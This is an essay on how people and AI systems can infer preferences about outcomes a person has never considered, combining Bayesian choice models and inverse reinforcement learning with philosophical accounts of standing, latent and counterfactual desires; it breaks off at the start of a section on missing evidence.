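# Inferring what people want about things they have never considered

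## The question and the ideas it depends on

Preference inference is the estimation of what a person wants from evidence such as their choices, statements or circumstances. Shopkeepers, doctors and small children all do it, and designers of AI systems want software to do it too, so that a system can act for someone without a complete list of instructions. Most methods start from what the person has done, so they have trouble with outcomes the person has never had occasion to act on. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2023) gives the example that he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom. He has never had the chance to show this, say by running away from one, so nobody could have learned it by watching how he behaves around scorpions.

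An unconsidered outcome is a possible state of affairs that a person has never thought about. For many people, a scorpion in the bedroom is one example. Most of them would object strongly if it became likely. Should a system that infers preferences credit them with a desire about it beforehand? If so, the system needs evidence and a way to avoid crediting people with desires they do not have.

### The value generalization problem

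De Font-Reaulx represents a person's values as a set of pairs, each with an outcome and a number for how the person would judge that outcome on encountering it. (He uses "value" because AI safety researchers do, and invites readers to substitute "desire" or "preference".) Behaviour can communicate only some of these pairs. Even if a system learned all of those correctly, they would not determine the rest, because many complete sets of values agree on the pairs the person has shown and disagree on others. The value generalization problem is to predict how a person values outcomes towards which they have never shown an attitude.

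People don't seem to value things strictly in proportion to how pleasant or painful they are. If they did, the problem would be easy. De Font-Reaulx's list of things people value includes burgers, freedom of speech, the preservation of the tiger and a proof of Fermat's last theorem, which have nothing obvious in common. He thinks these values are less disordered than they look, because people want many things for the sake of other things they want, but he accepts that a system without some insight of this kind couldn't solve the problem.

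It would also get stuck more often as it became able to do more. A program that picks the next song in a playlist only needs to know what the person wants to hear. A system that could drain a lake, redesign a city's water supply or release a new technology needs to know what the person wants in all of those cases, and how they would feel about the side effects. The record of the person's behaviour does not grow with the system's abilities. Some outcomes will have no precedent, so other people's behaviour will not fill the gap either.

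A system can sometimes ask people what they want, but they may not know enough to answer. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) describes someone who asks a shopping assistant for hiking boots and gives a size, a price and a colour. The depth of the lugs on the sole affects which terrain the boots are safe on, but a buyer who has never heard of lug depth cannot state a preference about it. The researchers tested shopping agents with simulated customers of this kind. One model, claude-sonnet-4.6, found the right item 94.3% of the time when it had the customer's full preferences at the start. When the customer began with only a few preferences, the model and customer together found the right item 27.6% of the time after five turns of conversation, and none of the five models tested got above 56% in any product category. The simulated customers follow rules that the researchers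 wrote, so these figures give little direct evidence about real shoppers. The researchers also ran a small study in which 25 people imagined buying a sweater and answered questions about ten of its features. Every participant needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature before stating a preference.

Even where questions work, no system could put every unconsidered outcome to every person. It has to infer some of the answers.

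### How to infer a stranger's preferences

People constantly infer what others want about things those others have never considered. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, yet he is highly confident that the cousin would rather not have a scorpion in his bedroom tonight. The standard formal account of such inferences starts with simpler cases, in which the observer has seen the person make choices.

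*The Child as Econometrician* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) applies the account to an experiment that Kushnir and colleagues ran with three- and four-year-olds. A squirrel puppet looked into a box of toys and took out five red discs. For some children, the box held only red discs. For others, half the toys were red discs, and for a third group only 18% were, with blue plastic flowers making up the rest. The child then had to pick out the toy that Squirrel liked. Over two rounds, children chose the toy that Squirrel had taken 0.96 times on average when the box held only that toy, 1.29 times when it made up half the box and 1.67 times when it was rare. The difference was reasonable because Squirrel's choices were evidence of a preference only to the extent that he could have chosen otherwise. Anyone who takes five toys from a box of red discs will get five red discs, but five blind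 draws from a large box with 18% red discs would all be red only about once in 5,300 tries.

To turn this into a calculation, Lucas and colleagues describe each option by its features. A feature is a measurable aspect of an outcome, such as being red or being a disc. Each feature has a weight, which is how much the chooser likes it (or dislikes it, if the weight is negative), and the utility $U$ of an option is the sum of the weights of its features. The softmax choice rule then links utilities to choices:

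$$P(\text{choose } i) = \frac{e^{U_i}}{\sum_j e^{U_j}}$$

where $j$ runs over all the options available. The rule makes people likely to take what they prefer without making them infallible. Between two options, the one that is ahead by a single unit of utility wins about 73% of the time, and a lead of three units raises that to about 95%.

The observer also needs a prior, meaning the probabilities it gives to hypotheses about the person's desires before it sees that person's behaviour. Lucas and colleagues use a bell curve centred on zero for each weight, so that a stranger is as likely to dislike red as to like it. Bayes' rule combines the two parts:

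$$P(\text{weights} \mid \text{choices}) \propto P(\text{choices} \mid \text{weights}) \times P(\text{weights})$$

For each possible set of weights, the observer works out how probable the observed choices would be if the person had those weights, multiplies by the prior, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. This gives a probability distribution over what the person wants, which narrows as choices accumulate. *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning* reports that later researchers tested the same approach on adults in more complex settings and found that it still worked.

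Features allow the method to make predictions about new objects. An observer who has learned that Squirrel likes red can predict his reaction to a red cube that he has never seen. But if nothing Squirrel did depended on a certain feature, the observer's estimate of that feature's weight doesn't change from the prior.

### One behaviour, many desires

Inverse reinforcement learning extends the idea from single choices to whole courses of action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores states or actions, and the program learns behaviour that earns a high total. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined the inverse problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Stuart Russell has since based a proposal for safe AI on a similar idea. Quanta Magazine lists its three principles: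 a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, it should start out uncertain what they are, and it should treat human behaviour as the ultimate source of information about them.

That last principle relies heavily on behaviour, which can be ambiguous. Quanta Magazine describes a two-armed robot in Austin, Texas, that watches someone put a fork to the left of a plate. One demonstration doesn't show whether forks go to the left of plates or on that particular spot on the table. A few more demonstrations can settle that, but other ambiguities are harder to resolve. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that a reward function which gives every action the same score makes every behaviour optimal, and so fits whatever the person did.

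Beliefs also make it harder to infer what someone wants from what they do. In an example of de Font-Reaulx's, Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and believe that the can contains tuna. Bayes' rule can weigh these two explanations. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all shoppers in Ben's position want anchovies, half want tuna, and one in twenty picks up the wrong can by mistake. Then a shopper who takes anchovies wants them with probability 95%. But suppose Ben is known to hate anchovies, so the system starts with only a 1% probability that he wants them today. After he takes the can, it is still about 84% likely that he wanted tuna.

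The behaviour was the same in both calculations, so the difference in their results came from the prior. The prior matters even more for an outcome the person has never considered, because there may be no relevant behaviour at all.

### Having a desire, having evidence for it, and acting on it

Discussions of an outcome a person has never considered can easily confuse three questions: whether the person wants the outcome, whether a system has evidence that they do, and whether that desire should guide what the system does.

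Whether the person has the desire depends on what a desire is. Philosophers commonly allow for standing desires, which a person has even while they play no role in thought, feeling or action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the case of a man who wants new skates for months but only occasionally thinks about them. Somebody who has never thought about scorpions in bedrooms is a harder case, because the man has at least thought about skates. De Font-Reaulx avoids the difficulty by defining valuing an outcome in terms of how a person would judge it on encountering it. Saracay and colleagues' position is odder, because they hold that shoppers construct their preferences during the conversation, yet their model assigns each shopper a target item in advance and derives the shopper's preferences from it, including preferences about features the shopper does not yet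 know exist. This choice is understandable, since scoring a benchmark requires a correct answer, but it leaves open whether a real buyer wanted a feature, such as a particular lug depth, before learning about it.

Evidence about what a person wants can be missing or misleading. A person may have an aversion that nothing they have said or done would suggest. The evidence may also strongly suggest a desire they don't have. Almost everyone wants their bedroom free of scorpions, but a few people keep them as pets, and a system that knew nothing else about such a person would reasonably but wrongly infer that they want what most people want.

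Suppose both of these questions are settled. De Font-Reaulx imagines someone who values smoking because they falsely believe that it hardly affects their health, and who would not smoke otherwise. The desire is real, and the system has correctly inferred it. Better preference inference will not settle whether the system should help this person smoke.

### False attribution and missed desire

A system can err by inferring a desire that a person doesn't have (false attribution) or by failing to infer one that they do have (missed desire).

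*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates false attribution with a healthcare assistant that watches a woman choose doctors. She always picks those who take time to explain treatments, even if she has to wait longer for an appointment. By coincidence, they have all been family doctors. The assistant concludes that she wants family doctors and steers her away from doctors in other specialties who would have explained things just as well.

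The researchers tested nine language models on cases built the same way. Each model saw between 5 and 40 choices in which a user consistently favoured options that combined a moral value with a superficial trait, such as avoiding harm and formal language. The models then had to predict which option the user would choose when one had the value and the other had the trait. On average, they picked the option with the value only 30% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. I don't think this shows that the models simply failed to learn from the data, because the choices they saw fit a preference for the value and a preference for the trait equally well.

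We judge the superficial answer wrong because we already assume that people care more about harm than about tone. Most people would share that assumption, but it does not come from the user's choices.

Some evidence suggests that people dislike it when an assistant presumes too much. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 participants judged answers to their own queries, and some of the answers drew on stored memories about them. The more aggressively an answer used those memories, the less favourably participants judged it, and existing automatic evaluators favoured the personalised answers more often than the participants did. False attribution is one possible reason, but a person might also dislike an accurate answer because it is intrusive.

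Dorsa Sadigh, who studies human-robot interaction at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine that people asked what they want from a self-driving car will say that it should avoid collisions. Very cautious cars avoided collisions but drove so slowly and braked so often that passengers felt sick. The passengers had also wanted a smooth ride, but it had not occurred to them to say so.

Avoiding false attributions of desires tends to make a system miss real ones, and vice versa. For example, a system that credits people only with desires they have already shown will rarely make a false attribution, but it will fail to act on desires they have had no occasion to show, such as not wanting to be stung by a scorpion.

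### Four test cases

The scorpion is the easiest of four cases that support different conclusions. The person has never thought about a scorpion in the bedroom, but they want to stay healthy and avoid pain, and they know or would quickly learn that a scorpion can hurt them. Few people would hesitate to say that this person wants it kept out.

In the next case, a woman has liked every cat she has met, but there is one kind she has never seen or heard of. It shares many features with the cats she knows and differs in a few. Her past reactions are evidence about whether she would like it, but no obvious purpose, such as avoiding danger, is at stake, and she may simply feel indifferent to it.

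In the third example, a man answers a survey question about how much he would pay to save a remote lake that is under threat. He had never heard of the lake before reading the question, but he writes down a sum. The sum may reflect a long-held concern for wild places, or he may have come up with it because he was asked.

Finally, a person may want a product, and be willing to pay for it, only after seeing it advertised. Without the campaign, she would never have had any interest in it. De Font-Reaulx's definition does not clearly distinguish her from the person with the scorpion, since each would respond strongly on encountering the thing in question. Anyone who thinks that the aversion to the scorpion existed before the encounter, but that the desire for the product did not, has to find some other difference between the two cases.

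## What it means to want something one has never thought about

A man who wants new skates has a standing desire for them while he fills in his tax return. The desire becomes occurrent when it starts to affect what he thinks, feels or does. An occurrent desire doesn't always determine what someone does, since a person making breakfast may still be thinking longingly of bed. It can also be unconscious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who clumsily destroys an inkstand because of an unnoticed desire for a new one.

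### Whether standing desires are real desires

Some philosophers hold that only occurrent desires are real. On their view, the man with the tax return is only disposed to desire skates, meaning that he would form the desire in certain circumstances. This view implies that someone who has never thought about a scorpion in the bedroom has no desire about it. It also implies that someone who worried about scorpions all last week but is now thinking about other things has no desire about them, which is harder to accept.

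The usual reply is that standing desires explain people's reactions. Nora isn't thinking about tea when she walks into her boyfriend's kitchen, but a new tin of it on the counter catches her attention. The tin stands out because she has a standing desire to know what tea is available to her, and it delights her because she has a standing desire to try new kinds. An opponent can answer that some underlying state makes Nora ready to form desires about tea, and that this state explains her reaction without itself being a desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants that this is possible, but holds that calling the state a standing desire fits better with how people ordinarily think about the mind.

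The reply is convincing about Nora, but it doesn't fully apply to the scorpion case. Suppose a woman who has never thought about scorpions quickly notices a small dark shape moving across her bedroom wall. A standing desire not to be bitten or stung would explain why. The explanation doesn't require a second desire about scorpions in particular.

### Five theories and two cases

Whether she has that second desire depends on what desires are. The table applies five theories to her and to the woman who has liked every cat she has met but has never met one particular kind. The philosophers who proposed these theories were considering other cases, so the verdicts are inferences from their definitions.

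| Theory | Wanting an outcome consists in | Does she want no scorpion in the bedroom? | Does she want to meet the unfamiliar cat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-based | being disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about | Yes | Doubtful |
| Pleasure-based | being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case and displeasure when it doesn't | Mostly | Yes, if she would enjoy it |
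| Attention-based | having one's attention drawn insistently to reasons for it | Not yet | Not yet |
| Learning-based | using representations of it to drive reward-based learning | No | No |
| Interpretationist | behaving, on the whole, enough like someone who wants it | Yes | Unclear |

The action-based theory has the most supporters. If the first woman came to believe that closing the window would keep a scorpion out, she would close it, so she already seems to have the disposition the theory requires. The case of the cat is less clear. The second woman might cross the road to stroke it, but she would do that for any cat, which suggests that she wants the company of cats in general.

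Critics think the theory counts some things as desires that aren't. In Dennis Stampe's example, a tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault. Nerves may dispose him to serve that way, though he doesn't want to double-fault. The theory may also exclude real desires. People seem to want things that no action of theirs could bring about, such as a committee deciding in their favour whatever they do. Defenders of the theory can call these attitudes wishes rather than desires, or insist that people still have some faint disposition to act. The dispute matters for unconsidered outcomes because many of them, such as the loss of a distant lake, are beyond the person's control.

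The pleasure-based theory fits half of the scorpion case. A scorpion on the pillow would horrify the woman, but an ordinary evening without one gives her no pleasure. She would feel relief only after a scare. On this theory, the second woman already wants to meet the cat, provided that meeting it would please her. The same reasoning implies that a shopper wanted a product before she saw the advertisement that made it appealing. Some philosophers also object that pleasure is normally an effect of getting what one wants, so it can't be the wanting itself.

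T. M. Scanlon's attention-based account is about occurrent desires. A person has such a desire only if the thought of the outcome keeps coming back to them in a favourable light, which has not happened to either woman. To cover standing desires, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests replacing actual attention with a disposition to attend. Judging either case then means guessing what would hold the woman's attention if the subject came up, which is easy in the scorpion case.

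Timothy Schroeder's learning-based theory is the strictest of the five. He identifies desires with the brain's mechanisms for reward-based learning, the unconscious process that makes a person more likely to repeat what has gone well. On this theory, the first woman doesn't want a bedroom free of scorpions if her brain has never represented one, because it can't learn from a representation it doesn't have. She does want to avoid pain, since representations of pain drive much of her learning. Many philosophers find the theory hard to believe because it allows for desires in a creature that could neither move nor feel. Schroeder answers that desire is a natural kind, like water, and that neuroscience may show it to be different from what people expected.

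Interpretationists treat desires as states of the whole person. A person has a desire if attributing it makes good sense of how they behave, given general principles such as that people pursue the means to their ends. Suppose we already read the first woman as wanting to avoid pain, and as believing that a scorpion in her bedroom might cause it. Then we should also read her as wanting scorpions kept out, and nothing further has to happen in her head. Philosophers who think of desires as parts of a causal network disagree. They can accept that she has the aversion to pain and the belief about scorpions, but they think reasoning (which may be unconscious) has to connect the two before she wants scorpions kept out.

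An interpretationist has less evidence in the case of the cat. The woman's past reactions make it likely that she would enjoy meeting it, but it isn't a means to anything she is known to want.

### Dispositional beliefs and dispositions to believe

A similar problem arises for beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* points out that only a few of the vast number of things a person believes can be at the front of their mind at once. The philosopher Robert Audi argued that people tend to confuse dispositional beliefs with dispositions to believe. A woman who knows that her brother was born in June has a dispositional belief. She believes it even while thinking about something else, because she has stored the information and can retrieve it. She has never considered whether her brother is less than eleven feet tall. If somebody asked, she would agree at once, but she would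 be forming the belief at that moment. Until then, Audi would say, she has only a disposition to believe it.

The same distinction applies to desire. The man formed his desire about the skates months ago and still has it. The woman has never formed a desire about scorpions, although she would form one immediately if the subject came up. The parallel with belief is closest on a theory that the table leaves out, which holds that wanting something is simply believing it to be good. On that theory, a disposition to desire something is a disposition to believe that it is good.

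There is some reason to distinguish being ready to form a desire from already having it. If they were the same, the woman would have separate desires that there be no scorpion in her left slipper, none in her right slipper, and so on without end. That looks more like a list of the consequences of one desire than a description of her mind.

How much this matters depends on what it means to store an attitude. Many philosophers think of beliefs and desires as internal representations, as though the mind kept sentences in a "Belief Box" and a "Desire Box". Schwitzgebel (2012), in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, rejects this view and argues that having an attitude mainly means being disposed to act, feel and think in the ways people regard as typical of it. Someone who loves baseball enjoys the games, makes time for them and looks forward to the season. For a narrow attitude, such as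 wanting a plum and not a peach, most of the pattern consists of what the person would do in situations that never arise.

If Schwitzgebel is right, the absence of any particular sentence about scorpions would not show that the woman lacks the desire. Audi's distinction then marks a difference of degree, and she is close to the desiring end because she has almost the whole pattern. For people further from either end, Schwitzgebel's earlier article *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* allows for "in-between" cases of believing, where it is not quite right to say either that the person has the belief or that they lack it. The woman and the unfamiliar cat may be such a case for desire.

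### Whether she already liked the cat

De Font-Reaulx does not need in-between cases. If the woman would judge the cat favourably on encountering it, by his definition she already values it, even though she has never thought about it.

One reply is that people don't use the word "like" this way. Before she meets or hears of the cat, she neither likes nor dislikes it, although she would like it if she thought of it. Similarly, a woman would probably say no, and be puzzled by the question, if someone asked whether she found her boyfriend attractive a year before she learned that he existed.

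The reply is persuasive about liking, which normally requires some acquaintance with the thing liked, but less so about wanting. The same woman might truthfully say that she had always wanted to meet somebody like him. If you asked people whether they wanted their bedroom to be free of scorpions last year, most would probably say yes, even if they had never considered the question. Ordinary usage therefore supports de Font-Reaulx about the scorpion but his critics about the cat, and he would need a further argument to treat the two alike.

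Suppose a man who has never eaten escamoles, the ant larvae served in parts of Mexico, tries them and enjoys them. It is also hard to say whether he liked them before he tried them. His enjoyment depends on his palate as well as on how escamoles taste, and his palate was much the same the day before. So he seems to have learned something about himself, though a sceptic could say he has learned only how escamoles taste. If he has long enjoyed rich, nutty flavours, a friend who knew this could have predicted that he would enjoy them. But the prediction rests on his liking for those flavours, and it doesn't show that he already had an attitude to ant larvae.

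He might also have spat out the first mouthful. David Lorell, who has written with John Wentworth about how people learn what they value, suggests that an inborn aversion to having ants in one's mouth can explain away the bad experience. If a man recoils from all insects, his disgust is weaker evidence that he doesn't value escamoles, just as a wet pavement is weaker evidence of rain when the sprinklers are on. This is a problem for any definition based on an encounter. The man may hate the first bite and love the fifth, and de Font-Reaulx's definition does not determine which of them counts. Lorell's approach avoids the problem by treating both reactions as evidence of something else, but he leaves open what that is.

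### Concerns that stand by

A concern that the woman has all along but seldom acts on could also explain the scorpion case. Pettit (2000) describes concerns of this kind in *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes*, which defends economics against a common complaint. The complaint is that economists often explain what people do by self-interest, although people outside markets mostly seem to act out of friendship, politeness or habit. Pettit answers that self-interest can control what people do without being what motivates them.

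Pettit assumes that people spend most of their time on cultural autopilot. They help a friend who asks, or return a telephone message, without thinking of their own advantage. But certain signals, which Pettit compares to alarm bells, make them consider it. The situation may be unusual, or they may have suffered in one like it, or they may notice that other people in their position are doing better. They then weigh the costs and benefits to themselves and usually do what serves their interests, though Pettit allows for self-sacrifice. People differ in how much they will put up with before they start to do this.

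Self-interest has what Pettit calls a virtual presence when it is only a standby cause, which would take effect if the actual causes of a person's behavior led them too far against their interests. He compares it to posts on either side of a ball rolling in a straight line. The posts don't start the ball or keep it moving, and they never touch it if nothing disturbs it. But they explain why the ball would stay on roughly the same line even if something pushed it.

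The scorpion case has the same structure. The woman goes to bed each night out of habit, without thinking about her safety, but she would think of little else if she saw a scorpion on the pillow. Pettit's model shows how she can have a concern for her safety now, even though it has no influence on an ordinary evening. This supports the idea of general standing desires, but it gives much less support to a specific desire about scorpions, since the concern she already has is for her own safety.

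Pettit makes his argument only about self-interest. He says it is an empirical matter whether the alarms reliably lead people to think about themselves, and his main evidence that they do is that writers on politics have thought so for at least 2,000 years. There is no comparable tradition of believing that people reliably defend remote lakes.

Dayer-Tieffenbach (2011), in *Invisible-hand Explanations*, doubts the model even for self-interest. She argues that people may routinely weigh their own advantage alongside everything else, in which case its presence is more than virtual. They may also fail to notice that their interests are in danger. She expects Pettit to answer that each person is the judge of their own interests, so somebody who never objects must be willing to sacrifice a lot. That answer would be a poor one to borrow for preference inference, because it would let an observer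 credit anyone with a hidden concern for anything and explain away their failure to show it by saying that the threat had not been serious enough.

Her other main objection is that people may change course once the alarm makes them consider their interests. Pettit wants self-interest to explain why patterns of behaviour persist, which requires that people generally decide to carry on as before. If they don't, the posts are more like the bumpers in a pinball machine. In *The virtual reality of the invisible hand*, Tieffenbach (2016) still calls the model a helpful gloss on such explanations, but doubts that it reconciles the economist's picture of the mind with the ordinary one. The objection does little to weaken the scorpion case, because the woman was concerned for her safety beforehand, whether she then shuts the window or moves out.

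### Why "would want it if it were threatened" is a flawed test

There are well-known counterexamples to the simple account philosophers have tried to give of dispositions, on which a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. Striking the glass is the trigger and its breaking is the manifestation. A test on which a person wants something if they would object when it came under threat has the same form, so it may face similar counterexamples.

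C. B. Martin imagined a dead electrical wire connected to a device, which he called an electro-fink, that makes the wire live the instant a conductor touches it. Touch the wire and current will flow, yet the wire was dead until then. The trigger creates the disposition that it was supposed to reveal. Something similar can happen with desires. A man hasn't thought about the clock in his attic for years and would not care if it stopped existing. His sister tells him that she is going to sell it, and suddenly he wants it. Before she spoke, it was true that he would object to losing the clock, but it doesn't follow that he wanted to keep it. (How often threats really do this to people is a matter for experiments.)

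A trigger can also destroy a disposition. Martin's device could work in reverse and cut the current whenever anything touched a live wire. In Aesop's fable, the fox wants the grapes until he finds he can't reach them, and then decides they were sour. Someone who tested whether he wanted the grapes by taking them away would conclude that he never had.

In other cases the disposition remains but has no visible effect. Mark Johnston discussed a fragile glass with packing inside that stops it from breaking when struck. The packing masks the glass's fragility without removing it. Similarly, an old man may want very much to stay in his own home, but the illness that threatens to put him in a hospital may also leave him too exhausted to protest. The woman who finds a scorpion in her bedroom may freeze in fear instead of getting rid of it.

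David Lewis proposed a repair for the cases in which the trigger changes the disposition. Roughly, a thing has a disposition if it now has some property that would help cause the manifestation if the thing kept that property for long enough after the trigger. The live wire has such a property and the dead one doesn't. The account is also right about the fox, because he would have gone on wanting the grapes if his state of mind had stayed as it was. Masks remain a problem, since the packed glass keeps all its properties and still doesn't break.

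The repair does not help much with the clock. The man may already have had a contrary streak that makes him want whatever he is about to lose. Together with his sister's announcement, that streak would produce the desire, so he would meet Lewis's condition. Meeting it shows that he was disposed to want the clock, but not whether he wanted it. That depends on what the disposition is based on. The woman's is based on her wish not to be hurt, which gives her a reason to keep scorpions out whether or not one is on its way. The man's contrary streak gives him no reason to keep the clock except that he is about to lose it.

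An observer can look at more than one trigger. Schwitzgebel holds that a disposition concerns what would happen across a range of normal conditions. A single failure to show it is excusable if something else, such as sleep or a foul mood, explains the failure. By the same reasoning, a single success shouldn't count for much. The woman would say that she wants no scorpions in her bedroom if she read about them in a holiday leaflet, or if a neighbour bought one as a pet. The man would shrug at every mention of the clock except his sister's.

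### Conditions that nobody states

People also have desires about outcomes they haven't considered in a more ordinary way, because they rarely spell out everything they want. If a man asks for milk without having thought about spoiled milk, and someone brings him a glass of it, he will not agree that he got what he wanted.

On most theories, to desire an object is to desire that some state of affairs hold, and the words a person uses may fit several. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Nora, who wants a cup of tea. She might want to possess one soon or some day, or to drink one soon or some day. The natural reading is that she wants to drink one soon, but even that is incomplete, since she might protest if the tea were very stale, laced with arsenic or brought by a robber. No list of such conditions will ever be complete, and Nora has considered few of them, if any.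 People can state a condition, as when somebody wants a beer later if they are not too tired, but most conditions go unsaid.

We can describe Nora's desire in two ways. Perhaps the conditions were always part of it, and she wanted fresh, unpoisoned tea. Or perhaps she just wanted tea, and would refuse the poisoned cup because she separately wanted to stay alive. The second description is simpler, because a single desire to stay alive explains why she would refuse arsenic, cyanide and anything else that might kill her. It also makes the case of the poisoned tea similar to that of the scorpion. On either description, Nora objects to arsenic before she learns what is in the cup.

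Some of these conditions are safer to assume than others. Almost anyone would refuse tea with arsenic in it. It is less certain that someone would refuse stale tea, since a thirsty person might prefer it to none. Whether Nora would mind a robber bringing her tea depends on what she is like, and perhaps on what the robber is like.

### Three grades

A standing desire is the strongest of three grades of desire. The person has already formed an attitude to the outcome and still has it, like the man who wants skates. A person can't have formed such a desire for an outcome they have never considered, though a general standing desire, such as the desire not to be hurt, may apply to it.

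The next grade consists of desires that a person's present desires and beliefs imply. The outcome may be a means to something the person wants, as a bedroom without scorpions is a means to not being stung. It may also be an instance of something they want. Not yelling at a drunken stranger under the window is one way of being civil, so someone who wants to be civil has a reason not to yell. When the person has never thought about the outcome, the implied desire is a latent desire, meaning one that an observer attributes to them based on something already true of them. An interpretationist will say that the person already has this desire, while Schroeder will say that they have only the desires it follows from. Both can agree that the woman would object to the scorpion because of what she wants now.

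A merely counterfactual desire is one that a person would form in other circumstances, but that nothing in their present psychology amounts to. The man with the clock has one before his sister speaks. So does the shopper, if the advertising campaign would create her interest in the product from nothing. But suppose she has a bad back and knows that better support would ease it. If the product is a chair that she would recognise at a glance as giving that support, her desire for it is of the same kind as the aversion to the scorpion, and the advertisement would only draw her attention to the chair.

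The lake case could fall into either of the last two grades. If the man who answers the survey already cares about wild places, and would count this lake as one of them, his desire to save it is implied. If the question produced his concern, the desire was merely counterfactual until he read it. The cat case likewise depends on whether the woman is fond of cats in general or only of the kinds she knows, and she may not be able to say which.

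A buyer who has never heard of lug depth wants hiking boots that grip, and deep lugs may give her that grip on muddy ground. But she has no belief that connects the two, so her present desires and beliefs do not imply a desire for deep lugs. That desire is hard to classify. Strictly, it is only counterfactual, meaning she would have it if she knew more, but all she lacks is one fact about boots. Whether a system should act on it anyway is a question about how far it can go in attributing desires to people.

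## Why behaviour says nothing about what was never at risk

A person who watches Pettit's ball roll in a straight line learns nothing about the posts on either side of it. Latent desires pose the same problem for preference inference. A man may care a great deal about a river, but if nothing he does could harm it, he will behave just like a man who doesn't care. This follows from the standard model of choice in a few lines of algebra, which also show what would have to change before his behaviour could reveal whether he cares.

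### Two clean routes and a poisonous one

The man can drive to work by a route that takes 20 minutes or by one that takes 30. Neither has any effect on the river. Let $f_1$ be the travel time in tens of minutes with a minus sign in front, so that it is −2 for the short route and −3 for the long one. Let $f_2$ be 1 if the river stays clean and 0 if the trip poisons it. His utility for a route is $w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2$, where $w_1$ is how much he minds ten minutes of driving and $w_2$ is how much he cares about the river. Since $f_2$ is 1 on both routes, the softmax rule gives

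$$P(\text{short}) = \frac{e^{-2w_1+w_2}}{e^{-2w_1+w_2}+e^{-3w_1+w_2}} = \frac{e^{-2w_1}}{e^{-2w_1}+e^{-3w_1}}$$

The factor $e^{w_2}$ appears in every term, so it cancels. A man who would give up his job to save the river takes the short route exactly as often as a man who would make no effort to save it.

Now suppose that the system's prior treats the two weights as independent, so that knowing one would tell it nothing about the other. Bayes' rule then gives

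$$P(w_1, w_2 \mid \text{choices}) \propto \big[P(\text{choices} \mid w_1)\,P(w_1)\big] \times P(w_2)$$

The choices affect only the part in square brackets. Whatever the system believed about $w_2$ at the start, it still believes after watching him.

Let $w_1$ be either 0 or 2 and $w_2$ either 0 or 10, with all four combinations equally likely at first. The man takes the short route five mornings in a row. The probability of this is 53% if he minds the driving and 3% if he doesn't. The system's probability that he minds therefore rises from 50% to 94%, while its probability that he cares about the river stays at 50%. Fifteen more such mornings would raise the first probability above 99.99% and leave the second at 50%.

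This holds even if the state of the river changes from day to day. If a factory upstream fouled it on Tuesdays, $w_2$ would still cancel, because on any given day the river is in the same state whichever way he drives. The man's choices are therefore no evidence of how much he cares about the river, whereas the choices of the woman who kept picking family doctors who explained things well were evidence that she liked at least one of the two features.

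Then a new road opens that cuts the trip to ten minutes, but a car driving over it will crack an old pipe and poison the river. If $w_1$ is 2 and the man doesn't care about the river, the softmax rule gives an 87% probability that he will take the new road. If he does care, the probability is about 3 in 10,000. His twenty mornings of driving are equally likely whether or not he cares about the river.

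### The system still has to choose a road

A self-driving car taking this man to work can't leave the matter open, because it has to choose a road. Many programs store a single best estimate of each weight. With a prior like the one Lucas and colleagues used, a bell curve centred on zero, the best estimate of a weight that the person's choices give no evidence about is zero. A car that did this would treat the man as indifferent to the river and take the new road to save ten minutes. It would have stored the same zero for someone who had passed up a hundred chances to keep a river clean, so a single estimate doesn't distinguish evidence of indifference from a lack of evidence.

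A system can store the whole distribution instead. The distribution would be narrow for the person who had passed up all those chances and as broad as the prior for the man in the car. This represents the system's uncertainty more accurately, but it may not change what the car does. If the car maximises expected utility, only the average of $w_2$ matters, and that is zero for a bell curve centred on zero, however broad, so the car still takes the new road.

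A rule that counts uncertainty against an option could stop it, as could a prior with a different centre. Some uses of inverse reward design, a method that treats the reward function a designer wrote as evidence about what the designer wanted, include such a rule. In the example with two possible weights, the average of $w_2$ is 5, which outweighs the ten minutes, so the car stays on the old route. It would switch to the new road only if it had started with a probability below 20% that the man cares. No amount of driving on the two clean routes can change that probability.

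Under a prior centred on zero, people are no more likely to want a river clean than to want it poisoned. Hardly anybody believes that, but we reject it because of what we know about people in general, which we did not learn from the man's driving.

### When one weight carries information about another

The cancellation of $w_2$ in the softmax rule doesn't depend on the prior, but the conclusion that the system learns nothing about $w_2$ does. It holds only if the prior treats the weights as independent. If the prior links them, learning about one also changes the estimate of the other:

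$$P(w_2 \mid \text{choices}) = \sum_{w_1} P(w_2 \mid w_1)\,P(w_1 \mid \text{choices})$$

Suppose the two clean routes are equally long, but one crosses a lane where toads migrate in spring. Let $w_1$ be how much the man wants to spare the toads, again either 0 or 2. Half of all people care about toads and half care about the river, but the two concerns tend to go together. Of those who care about toads, 80% also care about the river, compared with 20% of everyone else. If the man avoids the toads five mornings in a row, the probability that he cares about them rises to 94%, and the probability that he cares about the river rises from 50% to 77%. Further mornings can't raise the second probability above 80%, which is what it would be if he were certain to care about toads.

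The system reached 77% only because of the link, and the man's choices gave no evidence for that link. If he avoided the lane only because he had just washed his car, the system would still arrive at 77%. So a linked prior lets us use behaviour to infer what someone wants about an outcome that was never at risk, but somebody has to justify the link, whether by reasoning from one of a person's values to another or by observing other people.

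### Three ways for evidence to be missing

The man's behaviour didn't reveal whether he cared about the river because none of his choices affected it. Behaviour can also be uninformative because the person didn't know their choices made a difference, or because the system cannot represent that difference.

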